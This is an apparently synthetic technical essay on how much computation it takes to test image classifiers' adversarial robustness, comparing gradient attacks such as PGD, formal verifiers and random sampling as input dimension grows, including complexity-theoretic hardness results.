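# The computing cost of verifying, attacking and sampling neural network robustness on high-dimensional inputs

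## What is being checked and how its cost is counted

A classifier is adversarially robust if small changes to an input do not turn a right answer into a wrong one. Image classifiers often lack this robustness. A neural network that correctly names the object in a photograph may misname it after a change to the pixels that a person would hardly notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example, or counterexample. There are three common ways to test robustness. An attack searches for a counterexample with an optimiser, a formal verifier tries to prove that none exists, and sampling draws random changes and counts the failures. These methods give different information about robustness, and the computation they need grows differently as images get larger.

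### The margin and the perturbation set

A classifier takes an input x, a list of n numbers, and returns a score f_j(x) for each class j. It predicts the class with the highest score. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so n is 3,072. Each value runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255.

The margin m(x) of an image x is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. It is positive when the network classifies the image correctly. For example, if one of these images shows a frog and the network scores "frog" at 5.1 and the runner-up, "deer", at 3.9, the margin is 1.2.

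A "small change" is usually defined by distance. The L-infinity norm of a change is the largest amount by which any single value moves. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared movements. The perturbation set contains every valid image within a distance epsilon of the original in the chosen norm. For the frog, with the L-infinity norm and epsilon = 8/255, each of the 3,072 values may independently move up or down by as many as eight steps. With 17 options per value, there are about 10^3,780 storable images (somewhat fewer if any value is near 0 or 1), so trying them one by one is impractical.

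The same epsilon allows a much smaller change under the L2 norm than under the L-infinity norm. Moving every value of the frog image by 8/255 gives a change of L2 length about 1.74. An L2 limit of 8/255 would allow one value to move by eight steps of 1/255, or all of them by about a seventh of a step. Comparing two results therefore requires knowing the norm as well as the radius.

A classifier is locally robust at an input if no member of the perturbation set changes the outcome. Papers differ slightly on what this means. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) requires the prediction to stay the same throughout the set, while *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) requires it to equal the true label. The definitions differ only on inputs that the network misclassifies before any perturbation.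 If the network gives the same wrong answer throughout the set, it is robust under the first definition but not the second. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have no counterexample, uses the second definition.

### Three questions about one set

Let B be the perturbation set. An attack searches for an x′ in B with m(x′) ≤ 0. A verifier tries to determine whether m(x′) > 0 for every x′ in B or, equivalently, whether the smallest margin in B is positive. The existence of such an x′ is the negation of the verifier's condition, so a perfect procedure for deciding one would settle both. As Li, Xie and Li (2020) point out in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, an attack that always found a counterexample when one existed would be a complete verifier.

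Anyone can confirm a proposed counterexample with one forward pass, meaning one evaluation of the network on one input, but no comparably short check is known for the claim that none exists. Marro and Lombardi proved that for ReLU classifiers, whose units pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete and deciding that there is none is coNP-complete. Unless P = NP, no algorithm answers either question in polynomial time on every such network. This is a worst-case result whose proof uses networks built to compute logical formulas, and a trained image classifier may be much easier.

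Sampling needs one more ingredient, a probability distribution p over the perturbation set, for instance one that makes every point of B equally likely. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, then define what amounts to the violation probability:

P(m(X) ≤ 0) = ∫ 1[m(x) ≤ 0] p(x) dx, with X drawn from p.

The bracket equals 1 where the network fails and 0 elsewhere, so the integral is the fraction of perturbations, weighted by p, that the network gets wrong. They favor this measure because a yes-or-no answer discards information. Two networks may both have a counterexample even though one fails on one perturbation in a hundred and the other on one in a billion, and most applications tolerate some risk. The drawback is that the result depends on p, and a real adversary does not choose perturbations by sampling from p.

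Counterexamples can exist even when the violation probability is low. The scores of a ReLU network vary continuously with the input, so a point with a negative margin has neighbours with negative margins, which makes the violation probability greater than zero. That probability can still be so small that any practical number of random draws is unlikely to include a counterexample, which is why random perturbations so often miss counterexamples that an attack finds.

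### Sound, complete and undecided

Most verifiers compute a guaranteed lower bound on the smallest margin instead of its exact value. If the bound is above zero, the input is robust. Otherwise, the question stays open until the verifier refines the bound or someone finds a counterexample (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025, *Clip-and-Verify*). Suppose the lowest margin an attack finds for the frog is 0.4 and the verifier's lower bound is −0.3. The true minimum lies between these two numbers, so the frog's robustness is undecided.

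A verifier is sound if it never declares an input robust when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines correctly whether the input is robust. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "undecided" would be sound. A sound verifier's usefulness therefore depends on how often it returns a definite answer.

Tjeng and colleagues describe the difference between complete and incomplete verifiers in terms of the set of final-layer values that the network can produce from B. A complete verifier analyzes exactly that set, while an incomplete one analyzes a larger, simpler set that encloses it and may contain failures that no input in B can cause. Like an incomplete verifier, a complete verifier with a time limit leaves some inputs undecided, but a longer limit lets it decide more of them. The verifier in *Faster Verified Explanations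 for Neural Networks* (2025), for example, is complete in principle but gets 60 or 300 seconds per query, depending on the benchmark.

Many verification tools take a query that describes a counterexample, so "sat" (satisfiable) means that the tool has found one, and "unsat" means that the input is robust.

A weaker kind of guarantee may be wrong with a small probability fixed in advance, such as 0.1%. Li and colleagues call methods that give this guarantee probabilistic verification. These methods are mainly used for smoothed classifiers, which return the class a base network predicts most often when random noise is added to its input.

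### Two limits on robust accuracy

Over a whole test set these outcomes give robust accuracy an upper and a lower limit. Of N test inputs, let V be the number that the network classifies correctly and a sound verifier proves robust. Let A be the number that the network misclassifies from the start or for which an attack finds a counterexample. Then

V/N ≤ robust accuracy ≤ 1 − A/N,

and the distance between the two limits is the share of undecided inputs. Papers usually call the lower limit verified or certified accuracy. The upper one often appears simply as "robust accuracy", which is generous, because the true figure can only be the same or lower.

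Tjeng and colleagues tested a classifier at the frog's settings, CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity radius of 8/255. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the image in the direction that most harms the classifier and pulls it back whenever it leaves the perturbation set. PGD alone gave an upper limit of 23.48% on robust accuracy. Their complete verifier found counterexamples that PGD had missed, which lowered the upper limit to 22.71%, and its proofs set the lower limit at 22.40%. The verifier ran out of time on the remaining 0.31% of inputs. On one classifier for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the two limits were both 95.62% at a radius of 0.1, so the robust accuracy was known exactly.

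Gaps are often wider than this, even now. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, tested the CIFAR-10 network CNN-A-Adv with an L2 radius of 32/255. PGD gave an upper limit of 63.5% on the share of robust inputs. Their best verifier proved 49% robust, which left 14.5% undecided. A faster and looser verifier, α-CROWN, proved 0.5% on the same network. At least 48.5% of the inputs were therefore robust but α-CROWN failed to prove it, and anyone who saw only its result might wrongly conclude that the network had almost no robustness.

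The upper limit can be just as loose. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports a new attack that gave one MNIST classifier an upper limit more than 22 percentage points below the one from PGD. A wide gap between the upper and lower limits doesn't show which of them is loose.

Sampling can only lower the upper limit, which happens when it finds a random perturbation that the network misclassifies, a counterexample like any other. If the network classifies every sample correctly, neither limit changes, even after a million samples.

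### Units of cost

The basic unit is the forward pass. It suits sampling best, since each random draw costs one.

Attacks mostly need gradients. A gradient is the list of n rates at which the margin changes as each input value changes. Estimating it by nudging one value at a time would take at least n extra forward passes, or 3,072 for the frog. Backpropagation instead runs the network forward once, keeps the intermediate values, and works back from the output to obtain all n rates together. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey, reports that this takes a constant multiple of the computation needed for one function evaluation, always below six and typically two to three, whatever the number of inputs. In the survey's timings on a physics formula with 8 to 50 variables, the multiple stayed between 1.96 and 2.31, while the multiple for the nudging method rose to almost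 29.

The classical theory covered only smooth functions, which excludes the ReLU because it has a kink at zero. Bolte, Boustany and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* that, for networks with such kinks too, the work of computing a gradient is a multiple of the work of evaluating the network, and that this multiple doesn't depend on dimension.

Computing a gradient takes a constant multiple of the work of a forward pass, but the forward pass itself takes more arithmetic when the same architecture processes a larger image. Backpropagation also has to store intermediate values, so memory may run out before time does. As a rule of thumb, an attack of 100 steps takes as much computation as 200 to 300 forward passes. Some evaluations use far more. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner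 and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers of one set of problems screened images with a PGD attack of 100 steps and 1,000 restarts. Run in full, that attack computes 100,000 gradients for a single image, equivalent to about 200,000 to 300,000 forward passes.

Complete verifiers need another unit, the subproblem. When a first bound fails to settle an input, branch and bound splits the problem into two subproblems and bounds each separately. The split can divide the perturbation set, or it can fix the state of an unstable neuron, which is a ReLU that can be either on or off within the set. The neuron is then fixed as on in one subproblem and off in the other. Splitting on k neurons would produce 2^k subproblems if none could be settled early.

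The time needed to process a subproblem varies. Zhou and colleagues describe a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, of which 800 to 1,600 are unstable. Recomputing all the bounds takes about 10 seconds per subproblem, while a faster update takes 0.3 seconds. Graphics processors further weaken the link between the number of subproblems and the running time, since the verifier in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* handles up to 2,000 subproblems at once. Subproblem counts are therefore comparable within one tool on one network, but hardly comparable across tools or networks.

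Most verification results are reported in seconds under a timeout. Kaulen and colleagues define an "instance" in the competition as a network, a property to check and a time limit. Running times depend on the hardware, and an average doesn't show which inputs ran out of time. In experiments by Chiu and colleagues with a limit of 150 seconds, the verifier β-CROWN proved 0% of inputs on one MNIST network and took 150.00 seconds on average. That average is simply the limit, so it doesn't show how long the verifier would have needed to finish.

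### Input sizes, and what changes along with them

The problems in the table range from a handful of inputs to a full-sized photograph. ACAS Xu is a set of small networks that advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions, not an image classifier. Verification researchers have long used it as their low-dimensional test. The network sizes are from examples that Kaulen and colleagues list.

| Problem | Input | Number of inputs | Parameters of an example network |
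|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | aircraft state | 5 | 13,000 |
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 575,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 1.1 million |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million |
| TinyImageNet | 64 × 64, colour | 12,288 (9,408 after cropping) | 3.6 million |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 138 million |

A verification problem may allow only some of a network's inputs to vary. The ImageNet problems in the competition range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 values, so a proof about one pixel is no evidence that a verifier can handle 150,528 dimensions.

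From the top of the table to the bottom, the inputs grow about 30,000-fold and the networks' parameter counts about 10,000-fold. The customary radius also changes, but it does not always increase. Tjeng and colleagues used L-infinity radii of 0.1 to 0.4 on MNIST, but only 2/255 and 8/255 (about 0.008 and 0.031) on CIFAR-10. When a tool slows down between two rows, the cause may be the input size, the network size, the radius or the way the networks were trained.

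How a network is trained can affect verification time more than its size or number of inputs. Tjeng and colleagues verified two MNIST networks with the same architecture, 4,804 ReLUs each, at the same radius of 0.1. One had about 121 unstable neurons per image and took 3.52 seconds per image on average, while the other had about 546 and took 135.74 seconds. Their CIFAR-10 network had four times as many inputs and over 100,000 ReLUs, but took only 15.23 seconds at a radius of 8/255.

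Radius has a similar effect, because a larger perturbation set leaves more neurons unstable. In *E-Globe* (2026), an exact solver was relatively fast on ten MNIST images at a radius of 0.01 but took 161 seconds on average at 0.1, with the input dimension fixed at 784. To attribute a slowdown to dimension, an evaluator would need to compare two image sizes while keeping the architecture, training and radius as similar as possible. The usual benchmarks do not provide that comparison.

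## How the number of input dimensions changes the problem

The usual benchmarks change the network and the radius along with the image size, but with a linear classifier we can change the number of inputs alone. The classifier's worst perturbation has an exact formula, and its failure rate under random noise has a simple upper bound. Below, d is the number of inputs and n is the number of random samples.

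### A linear classifier under random noise

Suppose that the frog's margin is a weighted sum of its 3,072 input values plus a constant, and that all the weights have the same size, though some are positive and some negative. The margin is 1.2, as before, and every value may move by up to epsilon = 8/255. If each weight is about 0.025 in size, moving one value by the full 8/255 changes the margin by about 0.0008. When all 3,072 values move in the harmful direction, these tiny changes add up to 2.4, twice the margin, so a counterexample exists. Moving every value by only 4/255 would already bring the margin down to zero. (The calculation ignores the limits of 0 and 1 on pixel values.)

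If each value moves by an independent random amount, drawn uniformly between −8/255 and 8/255, most of the changes cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of 0.025, so a drop of 1.2 is 48 standard deviations from the average.

Hoeffding's inequality turns this into a guaranteed limit. It applies to a sum of d independent random terms, each confined to an interval of length L. The probability that the sum falls short of its average by t or more is at most exp(−2t²/(dL²)). Let c be the largest change in the margin that a single input can cause. Then L is 2c, and t is the margin, which is half the worst-case change, or cd/2. The violation probability is therefore at most

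exp(−2(cd/2)² / (d(2c)²)) = exp(−d/8).

The weights and the radius cancel, so the limit depends only on d. For the frog the limit is about 10^−167, and the true probability is even smaller. With five inputs the limit is 0.54, which is too loose to be useful, but the exact probability is easy to calculate. It is 2.5%, so random sampling would find a counterexample after about 40 draws on average.

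An attack finds a counterexample in one step at any input size. The gradient of a linear margin is the list of weights, so a signed gradient step moves every value by epsilon against the sign of its weight. This takes the frog's margin from 1.2 to −1.2. The attack needs one gradient and one forward pass to check the result, whether the image has 784 values or 150,528. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, prove that the smallest L-infinity change that reaches the boundary has this form. Its size is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights. For a linear classifier, the attack is therefore also a complete verifier, because if the full step fails, no counterexample exists within epsilon.

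This result depends heavily on the assumption of equal weights. If a single pixel value had all the weight, the other 3,071 would be irrelevant and the violation probability would be 25% for any d. For general weights, Hoeffding's inequality gives the same limit with d replaced by an effective number of inputs, (‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂)², where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. This number is d for equal weights, 1 for a single pixel value and about 0.64d for weights that point in a random direction. Random failures are thus rare because many inputs each influence the result a little.

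### Grids and random samples

Testing every point on a grid is infeasible for all but the smallest images. With only two values per input, a grid over d inputs has 2^d points, which is 32 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and about 10^236 for the 784 inputs of MNIST. Even if a nonlinear network passed at every grid point, this would not prove it robust, because it could still fail between them.

| Problem size | Inputs | Grid points, two values per input | Limit on violation probability in the linear example | Limit after 10,000 random draws without a failure |
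|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 32 | 0.54 | 0.03% |
| MNIST | 784 | 10^236 | 10^−43 | 0.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10^925 | 10^−167 | 0.03% |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 10^45,313 | 10^−8,172 | 0.03% |

The last column doesn't change because the statistics of random sampling don't depend on d. If the violation probability is v, the chance that n independent draws all succeed is (1 − v)^n, which is at most exp(−vn). This bound is about 5% when vn is 3. If v were 3/n or more, n draws would all succeed at most 5% of the time, so after n draws without a failure we can be 95% confident that v is below about 3/n. The rule applies to any network and any image size, as long as the draws are independent and come from the stated distribution. A forward pass takes longer on a larger image, but the number of passes stays the same.

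The number of passes does depend on how small a failure probability the evaluator wants to claim. Claiming a probability below one in a million takes about three million draws with no failures. Claiming one as low as the 10^−43 in the MNIST example would take about 3 × 10^43, although rare-event estimators can reach small probabilities with fewer draws.

After 10,000 random draws around the frog with no violations, an evaluator could correctly report a violation probability below 0.03%, while an attacker could correctly report a counterexample at half the permitted radius. Which result matters depends on where the perturbations come from. Sensor noise arises independently of the classifier's weaknesses, so sampling can estimate how often it causes violations, even on ImageNet, provided that the sampled distribution resembles the noise. If someone can choose the perturbation, a low violation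 probability gives almost no protection, and the evaluator needs an attack or a proof.

### The gap in real networks

Many neural networks, although nonlinear, show a similar gap between random and worst-case perturbations. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared the L2 distance from an image to the nearest decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes, with the distance to a boundary along a random direction. For a linear classifier with d input dimensions, the random distance is typically around √d times the shortest one. Only the part of a step perpendicular to the boundary brings the image closer to it, and a random step of length 1 has a part of only about 1/√d in any given direction. The factor √d is 28 for MNIST, 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet.

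They also studied an attacker who receives s random directions and looks for the best combination of them. The distance to the boundary is then about √(d/s) times the shortest distance, where d is the number of input dimensions. If s is 1% of d, the attacker needs a perturbation only about ten times longer than the smallest one. Optimising over a small fraction of the dimensions therefore removes most of the protection that high dimension gives against random noise.

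Fawzi and colleagues checked this formula on four networks (one for MNIST, one for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet), using 1,000 images for each. They divided the measured ratio of distances by √(d/s), so a perfect match would give 1. For subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of the dimensions, the averages ranged from 1.00 to 1.10. The largest deviation was on the CIFAR-10 network with a hundredth of the dimensions, where the average was 1.10 and the standard deviation 0.19. Both ImageNet networks averaged 1.04 at that fraction. An optimiser estimated all the distances, so each could be too large, and the smallest subspaces in the results table still had many more dimensions than a single random direction.

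Their theorem for nonlinear networks requires the boundary to be nearly flat, and how flat depends on d/s. For a single random direction on ImageNet, the boundary can curve no more sharply than a sphere whose radius is over 750,000 times the distance from the image to the boundary. The researchers could not measure curvature in that many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices, in which the boundaries looked nearly flat except where those of different classes met. The evidence that real networks follow the √d pattern therefore comes mainly from the measured distances.

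Franceschi and colleagues extended the comparison to other norms. For L-infinity noise, the ratio of the random radius to the worst-case radius is proportional to ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, the square root of the effective number of inputs. For a neural network, the gradient at the nearest boundary point replaces w. They fitted one constant on a linear MNIST classifier that separated the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. With the same constant, their formula closely predicted how much noise VGG-19, an ImageNet network, could tolerate on 200 images. According to the formula, uniform noise at ImageNet's dimension needs a radius about 158 times that of the smallest adversarial perturbation before 1.5% of the noisy copies are misclassified.

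The formula also correctly predicted that rough rounding of pixel values would rarely change the network's prediction, since rounding errors behave much like uniform noise. VGG-19 kept its prediction for most of 8,000 ImageNet images even under heavy rounding, such as to three bits. The formula was less accurate for noise added only to nearly white pixels. For images with many such pixels, the measured factor could exceed the predicted range of ½√d to 2√d. Franceschi and colleagues suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so the network's gradient is not a typical random direction with respect to them.

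### Estimating the nearest error from noise

The link between noise and distance can also run the other way: a failure rate under noise suggests how close the nearest error is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every input value. If a linear classifier gets a share μ of the noisy images wrong, with μ below one half, the L2 distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

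distance = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the distance is 0.23.

This formula doesn't contain d, which affects only the typical length of the noise, σ√d. In three dimensions, noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 0.17, so the nearest error is farther away than a typical noisy image. On CIFAR-10 the noise has a length of 5.54, and the nearest error is about 1/24 as far away. At ImageNet's dimension it would be about 1/167 as far away as a typical noisy image. A network that fails on 1% of visibly noisy images can therefore also have an error so close to the original image that nobody could see the difference.

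The distance to the nearest error grows very slowly as the failure rate falls. Cutting the rate from 1% to one in a million would only roughly double the distance, from 0.23 to 0.48. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with strong noise (σ = 0.6), the error rate must be below 10^−15 for the nearest error to be more than 5.0 away. A good score under noise is therefore weak evidence of adversarial robustness, even when the linear formula is right.

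They compared the formula with several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the σ that produced a 1% error rate and then searched for the nearest error with PGD. Most results were close to the linear prediction. In one ImageNet example with σ = 0.08, the network mistook 0.1% of the noisy images for a miniature poodle. The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at distance 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. An attack allowed to reach any wrong class found an error at 0.024. An estimate for one wrong class can therefore greatly overstate the distance to the image's nearest error of any class.

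The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality supports part of this account without assuming linearity. For any classifier with error rate μ under the noise, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The inequality does not guarantee this for the clean image. For example, a classifier could fail on every point more than 5 away from a CIFAR-10 image and nowhere else. Almost all noisy images with σ = 0.1 would fail, since their typical distance from the clean image is 5.54, but the clean image would be safe out to a distance of 5. An evaluator who uses a failure rate to estimate the clean image's distance to the nearest error therefore has to assume that the boundary is roughly flat.

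Adversarial training, which trains a network on counterexamples that an attack finds, can break this assumption. Of the models that Ford and colleagues compared with the formula, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated from it most. Its nearest known errors were farther away than its behaviour under noise suggested, so a noise test would underestimate its robustness.

In a more extreme case, an adversarially trained MNIST network was much more robust than an ordinary network to small worst-case L-infinity changes but less robust to noise. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. Under "pepper" noise, the figures were 27.5% and 81.4%. The adversarially trained network seems to have learned to round pixel values to dark or light, which removes small changes but not large ones.

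Ford and colleagues nevertheless recommend noise tests as a check on new defences. Several published defences had made gradients useless to attackers without moving the errors farther from the inputs, and none of them improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. If a defence doesn't improve accuracy under noise, that is a good reason to suspect it, but a robust model can also fail this test, as the MNIST network did.

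### What worst-case hardness means

Sampling is difficult when counterexamples occupy a tiny part of the perturbation set. Attacks avoid this difficulty by following the gradient, which for a linear classifier always leads to the worst point. In a ReLU network, the gradient changes whenever a neuron switches on or off, so a search can stop at a point that is worse than those nearby but not the worst in the set. Complexity theorists study whether a better algorithm could always avoid stopping at such points.

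A problem is in the class NP if the right evidence lets us confirm a "yes" answer quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For example, one forward pass can confirm a counterexample. A problem in NP is NP-complete if an algorithm that solves it quickly would let us solve every problem in NP quickly. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers we can confirm quickly, given the right evidence. Marro and Lombardi's two results, that finding a counterexample is NP-complete and ruling one out is coNP-complete, extend a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that checking linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete.

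Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a simple way to build a logical formula into a network. The formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and each clause becomes four ReLUs. When all inputs are exactly 0 or 1, every satisfied clause adds 1/3 to the output and every violated clause adds nothing. Soltanalian proves that rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so a network for 300 clauses can reach an output of 100 only if all the clauses can be true together. A program that could always find the highest output could therefore also determine whether the formula can be satisfied.

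Sampling avoids this difficulty only because it allows errors. *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) proved that deciding exactly whether the violation probability is below a given threshold is PP-complete, and PP contains all of NP. The hard cases are those very close to the threshold. With 784 black-or-white pixels there are 2^784 possible images, and one additional failure among them can change the correct answer, but no feasible sample would reveal it.

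A statistical test that may be wrong with a small, fixed probability needs much less computation. The test by Huang and colleagues takes time polynomial in the dimension and the size of the network. For a threshold of 0.1%, their rule for the minimum sample size gives about 9,000 draws at any dimension. However, their printed formula for the acceptance limit mistakenly uses v(1 − v) as the standard deviation of one draw instead of √(v(1 − v)). At a threshold of 0.1%, this would raise the risk of wrongly accepting a network exactly at the threshold from a nominal 5% to about 48%. Implementations of the test need the corrected formula.

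### Hardness in the dimension itself

In the logical construction, a longer formula usually needs more inputs and always needs more neurons, so the proof doesn't show which of them makes the problem hard. A large network with five inputs should be manageable if the difficulty comes from the number of inputs, but might still be hard if it comes from the number of neurons alone.

When a network has few inputs, a simple method that always works is to search each region of the input space where the network is linear. In a network with one hidden layer of h neurons, each neuron switches on or off along a flat surface, and these h surfaces cut the d-dimensional input space into at most about h^d regions. For two inputs and 100 neurons, that is at most 5,051 regions. The worst point in each region can be found with a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve in polynomial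 time. Each further hidden layer can split every region into up to about h^d pieces. Counting the output layer, a network with l layers therefore takes about h^((l−1)d) steps, apart from a polynomial factor. The method covers L-infinity perturbation sets, which are boxes with flat sides.

The running time grows quickly with d because the network's size is raised to the power d. For ten inputs and a size of 1,000, 1,000^10 is 10^30 steps. An algorithm that needed 2^d times the square of the network's size would take only about 10^9. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can keep the power of the network's size fixed as d grows. Formally, the problem is W[l−1]-hard in the input dimension, and the level of hardness rises with the number of layers, l.

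The basic proof encodes the problem of deciding whether a graph with coloured nodes contains one node of each colour, with an edge between every two of them. The network has one input per colour, and its value selects a node of that colour. The network's output has narrow spikes where an input's value matches a node and where the sum of two inputs matches an edge. The nodes are numbered so that no two pairs have the same sum. With three colours, the maximum output is 6 if a suitable group exists (three nodes and three edges) and at most 5 otherwise. A graph with thousands of nodes still needs only three inputs, because the hidden layer encodes its nodes and edges.

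The proof also gives a lower limit on running time, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the time to solve logical formulas with three terms per clause must grow exponentially with the number of variables. For a fixed number of layers, the exponent in the running time of any exact verifier must then grow at least in proportion to d. Simple enumeration is therefore optimal in the worst case, up to a constant factor in the exponent.

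A small input dimension d does not by itself make a deep network easy to verify, although enumeration is conceivable for ACAS Xu's five inputs. Froese and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single input if the number of layers can grow without limit.

### Would a little randomness help?

Worst-case examples sometimes stop being hard when they are changed slightly. The best-known case is the simplex method for linear programs, which can take exponential time on specially constructed problems but is fast on average once a little random noise is added to their numbers. Training leaves random-looking digits in a network's weights, so one might hope that verification avoids its worst cases in the same way.

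Soltanalian shows that adding random noise to a network's parameters does not make verification efficient in general. In this model, an adversary chooses a network with weights between −1 and 1, and independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11 (about 0.0005) then changes each weight and bias. No sound and complete verifier has a polynomial average running time for every such starting network, unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve all problems in NP, which most researchers consider very unlikely. This result holds even for networks with one hidden layer.

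The proof needs formulas in which the difference between "yes" and "no" is large. Håstad had already proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas that can be completely satisfied from ones in which every assignment violates at least 10% of the clauses. With 6,000 clauses, the network's highest output is 2,000 in the first case and at most 1,800 in the second, so a threshold of 1,900 leaves a gap of 100 on either side. The gap and the total effect of the noise both grow with the number of clauses, but at this noise level the gap grows faster. The chance that the noise changes the correct answer is at most exp(−C/8) for C clauses, which is negligible for large formulas.

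The theorem covers only small noise, and Soltanalian describes the constant as conservative, so larger noise might still make verification easier. The theorem does rule out the explanation that some networks are hard to verify only because their weights line up perfectly.

### Why trained networks may be easier

All of these theorems are about the worst network in a class, so a hard example is enough to prove them, even if training is unlikely to produce it. Marro and Lombardi explain that an average-case theorem would need assumptions about the training data and the learning algorithm, and such proofs exist only for very specific settings. Yet on small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a pool of seven ordinary attacks came within 5% of the exact distance to the decision boundary, on average.

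The enumeration formula h^d also overestimates the computation needed for image-sized inputs. With 784 inputs and one layer of 100 neurons, it gives 10^1,568. But 100 neurons have only 2^100, or about 10^30, combinations of on and off, no matter how many inputs they receive. Within a small perturbation set, most neurons cannot switch. If k neurons are unstable, meaning they can switch, 2^k linear programs are enough, and the input dimension affects only the size of each program. Soltanalian lists a limited number of unstable neurons among the conditions under which polynomial algorithms may still exist, along with special architectures and margins that result from training.

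Even 2^k can greatly overestimate the work a verifier must do. The easier of Tjeng and colleagues' two MNIST networks has about 121 unstable neurons, which allow more than 10^36 combinations, but their solver finished within seconds because it could rule out most of them in large groups. For anyone considering a proof for a trained classifier, counting the unstable neurons at the chosen radius is a more useful first step than counting the pixels. Bound propagation gives this count with little computation, but only a trial run will show how much of the remaining search the verifier can avoid.

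## Searching for a counterexample with attacks

An attack is usually the first test to run on a classifier, because it needs little computing and a successful attack is conclusive. When tools disagree about a problem in the yearly verification competition, for example, Kaulen and colleagues accept a reported violation only if the tool supplies an input that makes the network fail. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the image may be robust or the optimiser may have missed a counterexample.

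### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches the perturbation set B for the lowest margin it can reach. With the L-infinity norm, one run goes as follows.

1. Start from the original image or from a random point in B.
2. Run the network forward and compute a loss, a number that measures how close the network is to an error. This can be the margin itself. Many implementations use cross-entropy instead, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class.
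3. Run the network backward to get the gradient of the loss.
4. Move every input value by a step α in the direction that hurts the classifier. Only the sign of each gradient entry matters, not its size.
5. If a value is now more than epsilon from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 1, set it to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
6. Return to step 2, unless the margin has reached zero or the steps have run out.

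With the margin as the loss, each step computes

x_(t+1) = Π_B( x_t − α sign(∇m(x_t)) ),

where Π_B is the projection onto B. Suppose that α is 2/255 and one of the frog's pixel values is 100/255, so it may lie anywhere from 92/255 to 108/255. If a step takes it from 107/255 to 109/255, the projection puts it back at 108/255. In the linear example from the previous section, each step lowers the frog's margin by 0.6, and a run from the original image reaches zero after two steps. The gradient of a real network changes along the way, so practical attacks take tens or hundreds of steps. For the L2 norm, the attack scales the whole gradient to length α instead of taking signs, and shrinks the total change whenever its length exceeds epsilon.

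An attack run can get stuck before it reaches a counterexample, so attackers restart it from other random points. If each run finds a counterexample with probability q, then R independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − q)^R. If q is 1%, 100 runs all miss it 37% of the time, and 1,000 runs almost never do. If q is one in a million, 1,000 runs still all miss it 99.9% of the time.

The cost of the attack is

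steps × restarts × (one forward pass + one backward pass).

The number of inputs does not appear in this formula, because one backward pass covers them all. The number of steps needed to cross the perturbation set doesn't depend on the image size either. With α = 2/255 and epsilon = 8/255, any value can go from one end of its range to the other in eight steps. A larger image makes each pass more expensive, but it doesn't by itself require more passes. (A more complicated network may still need more steps or restarts, whatever its input size.)

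The first section described the screening attack that the organisers used for a set of vision-transformer problems. It used 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, which is a lot of computation compared with most published evaluations.

### Searching without gradients

An attacker who can see only the network's scores cannot use backpropagation to compute gradients. Estimating them with the nudging method from the first section would take about 15 million forward passes for a hundred gradient steps on an ImageNet image, compared with the equivalent of 200 to 300 for PGD.

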